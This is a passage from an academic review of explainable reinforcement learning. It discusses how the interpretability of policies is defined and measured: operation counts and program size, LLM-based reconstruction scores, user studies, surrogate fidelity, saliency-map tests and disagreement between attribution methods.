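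In a short passage on reinforcement learning, Dhurandhar and colleagues write that a δ-interpretable method would increase an agent's expected discounted reward by directing it to more rewarding states. Here the agent learns from the method, whereas explainable reinforcement learning is supposed to teach people about the agent.

The same reversal occurs in the paper's one worked example with a policy. Researchers used a Markov decision process to derive a policy for recommending a tour operator's products. In simulations, the share of customers who bought something rose from 0.3377 to 0.6167. The share who bought nothing therefore fell from 0.6623 to 0.3833, and δ is the ratio of the new share to the old, about 0.579. The target was the operator's old policy, and the new one was just as simple, but nobody tested whether a person understood it.

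### The user as a parameter

A sceptic can object that these definitions only move the disagreement to the researcher's assumptions and choices. Barbiero and colleagues take the user's hypothesis space as given, and Dhurandhar and colleagues let the researcher choose the target and the task. A researcher could even assume a user whose hypothesis space contains every neural network, and the structural condition would then exclude no network, however large.

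Researchers who build interpretable policies already make such choices, usually without a particular user in mind. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes a method that learns scheduling policies as programs. The method translates the raw state into "human-understandable concepts", then combines them in linear models within programs with a maximum depth of 4. The limit comes from earlier work, and the paper adds that it should vary with the complexity of the real situation. In the Standard Interpretable Model's terms, these choices fix a vocabulary and a hypothesis space without specifying which user they belong to.

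Barbiero and colleagues respond in the later paper by separating what is formal from what depends on the user. Once the premises are fixed, a model's interpretability is "fully and objectively determined". The choice of premises depends on users, tasks and domains, and researchers should examine it with user studies or other data from people.

The reply has some merit, because a researcher's written assumption about users can turn out to be false. Suppose a researcher claims that volunteers can learn Ben's rule from the one-line program. In the table, Anna's rule and Ben's differ only in column 3, so the researcher should test the volunteers there. Twenty starting cells drawn at random would include only three or four from that column, and someone who had learned only "nearest treasure" would still get 16 or 17 right. A researcher who hadn't stated the rival mental models might take that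 score as a success.

So far the formal work has tested the models more than the assumptions about users. *The Standard Interpretable Model* compared models against known shades of red and against concepts that software had extracted from text, and no person had to predict or repair anything. Researchers can apply Dhurandhar and colleagues' measure directly to people, as with the 47 students, without knowing which concepts those people use. But Dhurandhar and colleagues also allow a linear model or a short list of rules to stand in for a person, and the results then apply to people only if the stand-in resembles them.

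## Simulatability: whether a person can work through the policy

The formal definitions take the user's concepts and abilities as given. Simulatability is a more modest notion. It is how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy will do, given only the policy and the current state. Researchers who publish trees, rules or programs usually have something like this in mind. Saulières counts 88 works that explain an agent through such an interpretable policy, more than for any other way of explaining policies. In 34 of them, the interpretable policy is a surrogate.

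### One action or the whole policy

Lipton calls a model transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once. He suggests that a person should then be able to take the input and the model's parameters and "step through every calculation" in a reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity may span only several orders of magnitude. Even three orders of magnitude is a wide range. If a nurse can spare one minute to check an insulin dose, a medical regulator might well spend a thousand times as long, nearly 17 hours, on the same policy. The reasonable time for the same calculations therefore depends on the audience and the purpose.

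Lipton also noticed that a decision tree can become very large while the path from its first test to an action stays short. He therefore suggested two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed to produce a single output.

CartPole, a standard test problem, shows how much these can differ. The agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right, and it observes four numbers. One possible policy is a full decision tree of depth 6, in which every path runs through six tests. Another is a neural network with four inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Each hidden unit multiplies the four inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with 0, which makes 9 operations. Each output takes 4 operations, and the agent then compares the two outputs. Choosing an action with the network therefore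 takes 2 × 9 + 2 × 4 + 1 = 27 operations.

| | Full tree of depth 6 | Network with two hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| To compute one action | 6 comparisons | 27 operations |
| To read the whole policy | 63 tests and 64 leaves | 16 numbers |

Computing an action takes fewer steps with the tree, but the network has fewer items to read. The tree has 63 tests, each with an input and a cutoff, and 64 actions at its leaves, which makes 190 items. Even a full tree of depth 3 has 22 items, more than the network. A tree would need a depth of 27 to take as many steps per action as the network, and a tree that deep could have 134 million leaves.

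Which policy is less work overall depends on how often the person uses it. Suppose reading one item takes as long as carrying out one operation. Someone who reads the whole policy once and then works out n actions needs 190 + 6n steps with the tree and 16 + 27n with the network. The network is less work for up to eight actions, and the tree is less work for nine or more. Most people multiply more slowly than they compare, so the tree would probably become less work after fewer actions.

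A short policy can still be hard to check. A regulator may want to know whether an insulin policy can ever recommend more than 10 units. If the policy is a decision tree with 64 leaves, the regulator can read the dose in each leaf. A network with 16 parameters takes less time to read, but none of the parameters shows the largest dose the network can recommend.

Not all later authors have kept Lipton's two subtypes apart. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable prediction models, counts a model as simulatable if a person can both reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output. It enforces this in decision trees by limiting their depth, which restricts the effort of inspection and calculation, but not equally. Raising the limit from 6 to 7 adds one comparison per action and up to 64 leaves. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are stricter. They require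 a simulatable model to also be *decomposable*, which means that someone can explain every input, parameter and calculation in it. Lipton treats decomposability as a separate form of transparency.

### Forty thousand policies in plain Python

In a 2024 workshop proposal, Kohler and colleagues wrote that there were no tools for comparing, say, a tree with a program. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that needs no human participants.

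They started with trained neural networks from a public collection, which served as experts for 16 tasks: eight classic control problems such as CartPole, four simulated robots and four Atari games. For the Atari games, they gave the policies lists of objects instead of pixels. They then trained simpler policies to imitate the experts, with several algorithms, including the one behind VIPER. The simpler policies belonged to four classes:

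- linear policies, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs for each action
- decision trees
- *oblique* trees, in which a test can compare a weighted sum of several inputs with a cutoff
- small neural networks

Counting each size of tree and network separately gave 15 kinds of policy. Repeated training runs produced about 40,000 policies, of which roughly 35,000 were for classic control and only 400 for Atari.

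The next step was to *unfold* each policy, that is, to rewrite it as a plain Python program with every operation written out in sequence. Policies normally run through library functions, so a single line of code may stand for three multiplications or three million. One of their examples is a linear policy for MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Unfolded, it consists of three scores, and the agent takes the action with the highest:

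- push left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575
- coast: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × speed − 0.63
- push right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × speed + 0.054

A person needs 14 operations to find the action: four for each score and two comparisons.

Kohler and colleagues measured how long a computer took to choose each action, as a stand-in for the effort of working out one action, and the policy's size in bytes, as a stand-in for the effort of reading it. For the classic control tasks, they did this with and without unfolding the policies, which means translating them into a common language. Without unfolding, policies of the same class got almost the same values however many parameters they had. This would contradict earlier findings that people rate models of the same class differently depending on their size. Kohler and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of networks with logic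 rules because it timed both without unfolding them, so one side could benefit from faster code or hardware.

### Trees on time, networks on size

After Kohler and colleagues unfolded the policies, the two measures gave different rankings, as in the CartPole example but on a larger scale. Trees were more interpretable than networks when they measured time, but when they measured size, networks could rank above trees with a similar number of parameters.

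They also compared interpretability with reward. On LunarLander, in which the agent has to land a spacecraft, a neural network offered the best trade-off by either measure, while on Pong a tree did. More interpretable policies did not always earn less. On LunarLander, reward stayed the same up to a certain level of interpretability, and on Pong only policies above a minimum level of interpretability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that restricting a policy's complexity can help it generalise. On Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs, none of the simpler policies succeeded.

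The task itself had a large effect. Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the interpretability of their best policies from properties of the tasks. The number of inputs accounted for 81% of the total importance when the model predicted time, and 36% when it predicted size. For linear policies, simple arithmetic shows why. With n inputs and a actions, a person needs 2na + a − 1 operations:

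| Task | Inputs | Actions | Operations per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 67 |
| Pong | 20 | 6 | 245 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 18 | 6,497 |

If one researcher reports a fast linear policy on MountainCar and another reports a slow one on Pong, their methods may be equally good. The methods can only be compared on the same task.

The support for Kohler and colleagues' approach is weaker than they suggest. They consider it validated because it leads to conclusions similar to those of studies with people. Their time measurements do agree with user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations, but their size measurements agree with Lipton's remark about deep trees and compact networks, which is an argument, not an experimental result. Because one measure favours trees and the other can favour networks, almost any finding about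 people would have agreed with one of them. A direct test would be to give people the unfolded programs and check whether they take longest over the ones that take the computer longest.

The effort a policy takes a computer probably differs from the effort it takes a person, because a computer multiplies two numbers about as easily as it compares them, while most people find multiplying harder. Size in bytes penalises some things that help readers. For example, replacing the inputs s[0] and s[1] in the MountainCar program with "position" and "speed" would make the program longer but easier to read.

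### Counting leaves

According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), the field still lacks systematic criteria for explainability that do not depend on the user. Researchers who train decision trees often just count the nodes, as Bastani and colleagues did with VIPER. Kohler and colleagues object that a person passes through only a few nodes to work out one action.

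A node count also depends on how the tree is written. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned them. One step merges two neighbouring leaves that give the same action. The agent behaves exactly as before, but the tree has one leaf fewer and scores as more interpretable. The better score is reasonable if the aim is to measure how hard a particular tree is to read, but it means a ranking of two training methods can reflect which researcher pruned their trees afterwards.

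Their main algorithm removes the branches that the agent uses least, as long as the reward does not fall too far. On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the tree with 1,024 leaves earned about 90% of the original network's reward. The reward fell to 52% at 116 leaves but rose to 78% at 32. Reward therefore did not fall steadily as the tree shrank, and a researcher who stopped at 116 leaves would have reported a tree that was both larger and worse than the one with 32.

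Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that leaf count may not be a sufficient measure. They cite an earlier argument that people may find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if its attributes are easier to understand. They also call for user studies to find out which measures reflect human understanding.

### Questions a computer can answer

Another approach measures how hard it is for a computer to prove things about a policy. Bastani and colleagues compared how long it took to verify trees and networks. Kohler and colleagues point out that the two need very different verification software, so the comparison partly measures the software.

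Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, avoid this problem by proving theorems instead of timing programs. They call one class of models more interpretable than another for a given question if that question is computationally easier to answer for the first class. Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. In one of their examples, a system rejects a paper submitted to a journal. The paper's author might ask for the smallest change that would get it accepted, the smallest set of facts that was enough to get it rejected, or the share of papers with certain features that the system accepts.

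| Question | Generalised decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the output | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set of inputs that settles the output | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Number of possible inputs that give a yes | Easy | Hard | Hard |

"Easy" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no known method meets that limit, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Trees do better than networks on all three questions. Between trees and linear models, the ranking depends on the question, so purpose matters even when a computer answers the questions.

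Barceló and colleagues tested whether a formal notion of interpretability agrees with common beliefs about the subjective one, and on trees and networks it does. They do not claim that their notion is the right one. Their results describe how the work of answering questions about a model can grow as models get larger, and we can conclude little from them about any particular small model. For a network with four yes-or-no inputs, anyone can list all 16 possible inputs and answer every question in the table from that list. The results also concern answers that a computer gives about a model, which a user can read without working through the model.

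Kohler and colleagues tested whether verification time agrees with their own two measures, using 500 random questions for each task. A meaningful question of this type for LunarLander would be whether the policy could ever push the spacecraft downwards when it is already close to the ground. For linear policies and networks that control simulated robots, smaller or faster policies took less time to verify. They left out trees because these would have required different software. The test therefore supports their measures for comparing networks of different sizes, but does not help to decide between a network and a tree.

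### A language model as the reader

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, note that researchers usually just present a program and claim that it is interpretable. They object that a neural network is also a program in a suitably chosen language, so being a program does not guarantee interpretability. They instead measure interpretability with three copies of the language model GPT-4. The first explains the program in plain words. The second checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon. The third tries to rewrite the program from the explanation alone. The score is how closely the best of five attempts matches the original program's behaviour.

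The ban on jargon and line-by-line description is essential because, without it, the first copy could dictate a neural network's weights one by one and the third could rebuild the network, even though neither had explained anything.

Bashir and colleagues first tried the method on ten ordinary programming problems, such as sorting a list. GPT-4 could rebuild all the normal programs but none of the deliberately obscure ones, which were winning entries in a contest for unreadable code. They then used 20 policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. The rebuilt policies chose the same action as the originals in about 94% of situations. Agreement fell to 87% when the researchers added 10 useless lines to each original, and to 73% when they added 23. A policy picked at random from the same set also agreed with the original 73% of the time, so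 by this measure the explanations were practically worthless with the longer padding. For policies that people had written, agreement was 98% without padding and 85% with 71 useless lines.

These results show that padding confuses GPT-4. It is an assumption that padding would confuse people as much, and Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard. They also warn that a language model may have more information about strategy games than the beginners who are supposed to learn from a policy, or less about an unusual programming language than its users. A stronger model might be less affected by the padding and give the same program a higher score, although the program would be no easier for a person to read.

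The language model may also fill gaps that would leave a person stuck. In the paper's example, the explanation says that a unit that cannot train workers stays idle and guards the base, but the original program instructs it to attack any enemy in range. The third copy still restored the correct instruction, perhaps because it had a description of the game's programming language. A reader with only the explanation would have believed the unit does nothing.

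### People working through a policy by hand

Experiments with people would settle some of these questions, but there is no standard way to run them. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes two ways to score people who try to reproduce a model's output. An earlier study of linear models measured how far people's estimates were from the correct number, while the paper's own survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The first method gives credit for coming close, which makes sense for a predicted price. It makes less sense for a policy's action, because a prediction of "left" is not close to correct when the agent goes right.

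*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports a user study in which people found it easier to reproduce the outputs of decision trees than those of neural networks or of logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the inputs. Because participants consistently failed with the largest networks, the paper suggests that people may struggle with more than 100 operations. But none of the trees or regressions in the study required as many operations as those networks, so the difficulty could also come from the networks' structure. If the limit is roughly 100 operations, a person could work through the CartPole network and the linear policy for LunarLander, but not the linear policy for Pong.

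In a later study on reinforcement learning policies, reported in *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), 50 people traced a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man. Each participant saw the tree and four situations from the game, and had to say which action the tree would give. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time, then asked participants how much they trusted the tree. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a very similar study with 30 people, all with prior training in reinforcement learning.

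Both studies used only a tree, so neither can show that trees are easier to work through than other types of model. Qian and colleagues list a comparison of several types as future work. They credit the task to Kohler and colleagues, who had aimed to evaluate policies without human participants. Using people is an improvement, but what the participants were shown raises another problem.

### Inputs that mean nothing to the reader

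In the study by Qian and colleagues, a neural network first compresses the game screen into 16 numbers, F₁ to F₁₆. The tree's tests use these numbers rather than ghosts, walls or pellets. In one worked example, the first test is whether F₁₃ is at most 0.81. It is 6.81, so the reader goes right. F₇ is 0.00, below its cutoff of 1.97, and F₁₁ is 11.71, below its cutoff of 20.08, which leads the reader to action 7.

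Anyone who can compare two numbers can do this. A participant could get all four situations right without knowing whether Ms. Pac-Man was fleeing from a ghost or chasing a cherry. By Lipton's definition, the tree is highly simulatable and fails only the separate requirement of decomposability, which he says disqualifies models with anonymous features. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would not call the tree simulatable, because their definition of the term includes decomposability. Whether the study measured simulatability or only part of it therefore depends on which definition is used.

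Most of the proxies above would not capture the difference. Suppose someone discovered that F₁₃ is the distance to the nearest ghost and wrote this into the tree. The tree would still have the same number of leaves, take the same time to run, and be just as easy to verify. Its size in bytes would increase because the new name is longer, so by that measure it would count as less interpretable, even though a reader could now learn something about the game from the first test.

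Qian and colleagues acknowledge the problem and hope to give the features meanings in future work. They note that the difficulty is smaller in LunarLander, where the inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle. In their workshop proposal, Kohler and colleagues had asked for policies to use meaningful inputs, such as objects instead of pixels, and their later experiments did this for Atari. Their results therefore apply to tasks whose inputs are already meaningful. If a large network first has to find the objects on the screen, its computations help determine the agent's action but do not appear in the unfolded program.

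Some researchers use language models to explain their readable policies. Qian and colleagues had one explain their trees and equations, and *Scheduling That Speaks* presents ChatGPT's interpretation of a scheduling program. These explanations may well help readers, but they also suggest that being able to work through a policy was not enough. Readers also can't easily tell whether a language model's explanation of F₁₃ is based on what F₁₃ stands for or is a guess.

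### One action and a whole episode

Simulatability was designed for models that give a single answer, but an agent takes a sequence of actions. Someone who can work out each action may still not understand the agent's overall behavior.

A person could correctly calculate a thousand actions of the linear policy for MountainCar without noticing the strategy that solves the game. Near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, pushing left scores highest if the car is rolling left faster than about 0.009. Otherwise pushing right scores highest, except when the car is rolling right at almost its top speed. So the policy usually pushes the car the way it is already rolling, and each swing carries it higher.

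On the grid with the two treasures, a reader can use the three-test tree to find the short-sighted agent's next move with two comparisons. To find where the agent will end up if it starts at column 3, row 6, the reader must trace eight moves, three to the right and five down, which takes 16 comparisons. With the one-line program, the reader counts the steps to both treasures and then needs only one comparison to find the destination. The tree's advantage for predicting the next move therefore does not carry over to predicting the destination.

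Kohler and colleagues discuss this difference from supervised learning, where a model makes separate predictions. They added up the computing time over entire episodes and found the same trade-offs with reward as for single actions. They also point out that the length of an episode can depend on the policy, which makes such totals hard to interpret. In CartPole, for example, the episode ends when the pole falls, so a policy that keeps it up twice as long takes twice as much computing time. The better policy would therefore count as less interpretable. The total also measures only the effort of choosing each action, not the effort of foreseeing the situations in which the agent will have to choose.

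To foresee these, the reader needs to know how the environment responds, which is not part of the policy. One example is a MicroRTS program that GPT-4 rebuilt. The original gives training workers top priority by putting the instruction in an inner loop that runs first. The rebuilt version puts it in the main loop, where other units could apparently use up the resources before the base gets its turn. Bashir and colleagues explain that both programs nevertheless begin by training workers. At the start of the game the player has no barracks and cannot yet afford one, so the instructions to train soldiers have no effect. The programs play alike because of what a barracks costs, but that cost appears in neither program, so a reader comparing the two texts might conclude that the rebuilt one neglects its workers.

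## Fidelity: whether the explanation is true of the policy

Working through a surrogate policy by hand does not help anyone understand the original agent if the surrogate behaves differently. *Fidelity*, which some researchers call *faithfulness*, is how accurately an explanation or surrogate describes the policy. Researchers can usually measure it without human participants, but there are many ways to do so, and they can rank the same explanations differently. Fidelity therefore may not avoid the problems of the earlier definitions.

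The most obvious measure of a surrogate policy's fidelity is *agreement*, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the original policy. Another is the return the surrogate earns when it acts in the original's place. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) reports both for a surrogate that combines several small decision trees. In five environments, this surrogate earned more reward than VIPER's trees and mispredicted fewer of the original's actions.

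Sometimes two surrogates are equally faithful, so fidelity can't be used to choose between them. On a 10 by 10 grid, a 21-node VIPER tree and a 3-node model by Vasic and colleagues both reproduced the original policy exactly. A researcher would have to choose between them by ease of reading, and the smaller model is not necessarily easier to read, because its one test uses a weighted sum of the two coordinates.

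### What 99% agreement means

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the original policy on 99% of steps and its errors are independent. It has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step episode without a disagreement. For 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 90% chance over 100 steps, the surrogate would need to agree on about 99.9% of them.

Real errors are rarely independent, because a deterministic surrogate makes the same mistake every time it returns to the same state. If every episode passes through one such state, every episode contains a disagreement, even at 99% agreement. With the same agreement rate, the surrogate could instead be wrong on every step of one episode in a hundred and match the policy throughout the other 99.

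Where the errors occur also matters. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every step it completes safely on a 100-step road, and must swerve around a fallen tree at step 20. One surrogate copies every action except the swerve. It agrees with the original policy on 99% of the original's steps, but crashes and earns 19 points. Another surrogate swerves correctly but changes lanes unnecessarily on 30 steps of empty road. It agrees on only 70% of steps but earns all 100 points.

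Bastani and colleagues proved that this gap can be extreme by constructing an environment in which the original policy earns T points in T steps. A policy that always goes left earns nothing, even though the share of steps on which it disagrees with the original shrinks towards zero as T grows. A policy that always goes right falls less than one point short of the original, despite disagreeing with it on a substantial share of steps however large T is.

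They also connected the two measures. If the researcher weights each disagreement by the value it loses and averages this loss over the states the surrogate itself visits, the average times the number of steps equals the shortfall in return. This is why VIPER concentrates on important states. The weighting may matter less in practice than the proof suggests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* found that trees of the same size played Pong about equally well with and without the weighting.

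### Five scores for the same surrogate

The grid with the two treasures shows how much the score can depend on the measure. One surrogate for the short-sighted agent is the one-test tree, which always takes the large treasure. The other follows Anna's rule and goes to the nearest treasure.

| Measure | One-test tree | Nearest treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Same action, all 34 cells counted equally | 68% | 82% |
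| Same action, on the agent's own routes | 73% | 95% |
| Same action, on the surrogate's routes | 91% | 95% |
| Same action, cells weighted by importance | 92% | 97% |
| Average reward, compared with the agent's | 141% | 78% |

With routes started once from every cell, the average undiscounted reward is 7.09 for the agent, 10 for the tree and 5.5 for the nearest-treasure rule. The tree does much better on its own routes than on the agent's because it leaves columns 1 and 2 as quickly as it can, so it spends few steps where it is wrong.

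The nearest-treasure rule scores better than the tree on all four measures of agreement, but the tree earns more reward. The tree also earns more than the agent, because it does not reproduce the agent's fault. This makes it a less accurate description of the agent, even though it would perform better in the agent's place. A researcher who uses return to measure fidelity should therefore penalise a surrogate for earning more than the agent as well as for earning less.

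### Measuring explanations that choose no actions

A saliency map does not choose actions, so a researcher can't measure its agreement with the agent directly. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual alternative of disturbing the inputs or states that the explanation marks as critical and measuring how much worse the agent performs. A larger drop counts as higher fidelity. Some researchers report several fidelities for one explanation, as *xSRL* (2024) does for the agent's action, its selection of a policy, and its estimates of risk and of success at the task. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* uses fidelity to score sets of demonstration runs.

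Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, built a benchmark to compare methods that score the importance of an agent's inputs. It contains six games. Four supply the state as a list of numbers: CartPole, LunarLander, Flappy Bird and Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game with 520 inputs. The other two, Breakout and Pong, supply images. The benchmark has four measures of fidelity:

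- *AIM*: replace the important inputs with zeros and count how often the action stays the same (lower is better).
- *AUM*: do the same with the unimportant inputs (higher is better).
- *PGI*: add a little random noise to the important inputs and measure how much the agent's output changes (higher is better).
- *PGU*: do the same with the unimportant inputs (lower is better).

A fifth measure, *RIS*, is a measure of stability: the largest ratio of the relative change in the explanation to a small relative change in the input. Lower is better.

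Xiong and colleagues compared seven methods on the games with numerical inputs. Their own, TabularSHAP, trains a collection of decision trees to imitate the agent and then applies SHAP to the trees. DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients use gradients, which show how the network's output responds to tiny changes in its inputs. TabularLIME fits a simple model around one state, while perturbation saliency (the method of Greydanus and colleagues) and SARFA disturb the inputs. These are the results for CartPole:

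| Method | AIM ↓ | AUM ↑ | PGI ↑ | PGU ↓ | RIS ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | **0.134** | **0.960** | 0.452 | 0.522 | 30.7 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.377 | 0.740 | 0.651 | 0.324 | 21.1 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.268 | 0.827 | **0.655** | 0.312 | 18.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.260 | 0.837 | 0.654 | **0.311** | **13.7** |
| SARFA | 0.602 | 0.558 | 0.503 | 0.569 | 54.2 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.556 | 0.574 | 0.411 | 0.569 | 54.7 |
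| TabularLIME | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 | 34.1 |

TabularSHAP comes first on both measures that use zeros but sixth out of seven on PGI. TabularLIME is last on AIM and nearly level with the best methods on PGI. Across the four games with numerical inputs, TabularSHAP has the best result in seven of the eight comparisons that use zeros. Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average results on PGI and PGU to the noise, and say that perturbation lacks a solid theoretical basis. The method may also be partly responsible, because its trees learn only which action the agent takes, whereas PGI and PGU depend on the agent's numerical outputs.

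Replacing an input with zero can create a different situation instead of marking the input as missing. In CartPole, for example, an angle of zero means that the pole is upright. Stability does not establish fidelity either, since an explanation that gave the same scores in every state would be perfectly stable, whatever the policy did.

A faithful explanation can also expose a fault outside the policy. In another NetEase game, bots kept attacking twice before a special move when they should have attacked once. TabularSHAP indicated that a bot attacked again because its input listed the special move as unavailable. The explanation was true of the bot, but the input was wrong because of a programming error. After the developers fixed the error, the bots learned the right sequence.

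### What researchers read into saliency maps

The perturbation maps of Greydanus and colleagues correctly show how the network's scores change when someone blurs part of the screen, but researchers usually want to conclude more. Of the 46 claims that Atrey, Clary and Jensen collected in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with additional evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

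They tested three such explanations by changing the game instead of blurring pixels. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and agents are known for digging a tunnel through it. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move when the tunnel moves. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways, and in another test also moved the ball and paddle, but the pattern did not carry over, so it depended on the tunnel's position on the screen.

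In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. The researchers suspected that the agent used the score to find its way around the board. When they fixed the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, the agent earned less reward, by amounts that varied with the change, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The agent depended on the score in some way, but the map could not show which changes would harm its play. The researchers had also noticed that enemies seemed brighter when close to the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames did not support this, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness.

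Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but not for confirming them. They tested agents trained with one algorithm on two games, so the three explanations could still be true of other agents. The underlying problem extends beyond saliency maps. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) describes a neuron in a translation model that responds to male doctors. If every doctor in the data is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron could stand for either "doctor" or "male", and finding out which requires different data.

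Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, turned this kind of test into a benchmark. They trained three agents in Crafter, a game of exploration and survival. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of an agent and derives five predictions from it, each about what the agent will do after a specified change to the game. The researchers then make the change and run the agent. Explanations by an ordinary language model scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions derived from them were correct. When the explaining model had to test its claims on the agent before answering, this rose to 46%. Telling it only to reflect on its draft raised the figure to 18%.

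These percentages are not the share of true statements in an explanation. The test depends on the explanation, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may have an easier test than one that describes the agent's whole strategy.

### Six methods and one model

Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction, so researchers who can't tell whether an explanation is true may not be able to rely on several methods agreeing. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen such disagreement. The data scientists did not mind scores on different scales, but they expected methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, their order of importance and the direction of their effects.

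Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same position. On images, agreement depended on the unit being scored. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. In 86% of responses to a separate survey question about how to resolve such disagreements, people described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they had no solution.

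Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In column 5, the tiny network from an earlier section gives "right" a score of 2.4, and a tiny change in the column number leaves that score unchanged, so a gradient method would give the column an importance of 0. Comparing column 5 with column 2 would give it 0.75, because "right" scores 1.65 there. Replacing the column number with zero would give it 1.75, although the grid has no column 0. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and with several inputs such differences can change which input ranks as most important.

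*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers control during training how much explanation methods disagree about a model. This may be convenient, but it changes the model, and two methods that agree can both be misleading. *XAI-Units* (2025) instead proposes checking the methods with unit tests, which in software engineering are small tests that each check one piece of behaviour.

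Fidelity is particularly hard to judge for the written reasoning of language models. Many of these models learn partly by reinforcement learning, so the model is the policy and each token it writes is an action. Researchers dispute whether the reasoning a model writes before an answer reflects the computation behind that answer. Barbiero and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's answers depended mostly on things its written reasoning did not capture, which suggests that much is missing. This does not show that the text is false, since the network might go through similar steps without relying on the text. Even if an answer depended entirely on the text, the text could still be incomplete, because it might leave out whatever led the model to write it. Fluent text is not necessarily faithful either, as the Crafter experiment showed for language models that explain another agent. Researchers cannot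 settle the dispute until they decide whether faithful reasoning must produce the answer or only describe how the network produces it.

### Whether fidelity escapes subjectivity

There is a good case that fidelity does not depend on the reader's confidence or background. Once a researcher has chosen the states and the measure, anyone who counts will find that the one-test tree matches the short-sighted agent in 68% of cells. Some conclusions also hold under several measures. For example, the nearest-treasure rule beats the tree on all four measures of agreement.

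Some choices of input changes are better than others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a set of input changes and a tolerance for error, and requires that the model's training has prepared it for those changes. Under this definition, a researcher could not test the tiny network by moving the agent to column 0, because its training did not prepare it for that change.

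But someone still has to choose what the explanation must match. Suppose a self-driving car brakes if its left radar and left camera both detect an obstacle, or if its right radar and right camera both do. When all four sensors detect an obstacle, one explanation of why the car braked names the left radar and left camera, and another names the two radars.

Two common measures rank these explanations in opposite orders. *Sufficiency* measures whether the inputs in an explanation are enough to produce the decision. The left radar and left camera are enough to make the car brake, but the two radars are not. *Comprehensiveness* measures whether the decision changes when those inputs are removed. The car would still brake without the left radar and left camera, but not without the two radars. A passenger who wants to know whether the car had good reason to brake needs to know about sufficiency,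 while an engineer who worries about a radar failure needs to know about comprehensiveness.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that such reversals can occur between any two of three established measures: these two and one that compares predicted with actual changes in the output. They analysed eight measures and found that each combines choices about which inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to aggregate the results. They argue that all eight test an explanation against the model's behaviour, but that a list of important inputs does not specify a claim about that behaviour. People have to supply the claim based on the explanation's purpose.

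The choice of measure can also favour some methods in advance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a measure that checks whether the scores of all inputs add up to the change in the model's output. Methods that guarantee this by design always pass, even if they have other flaws.

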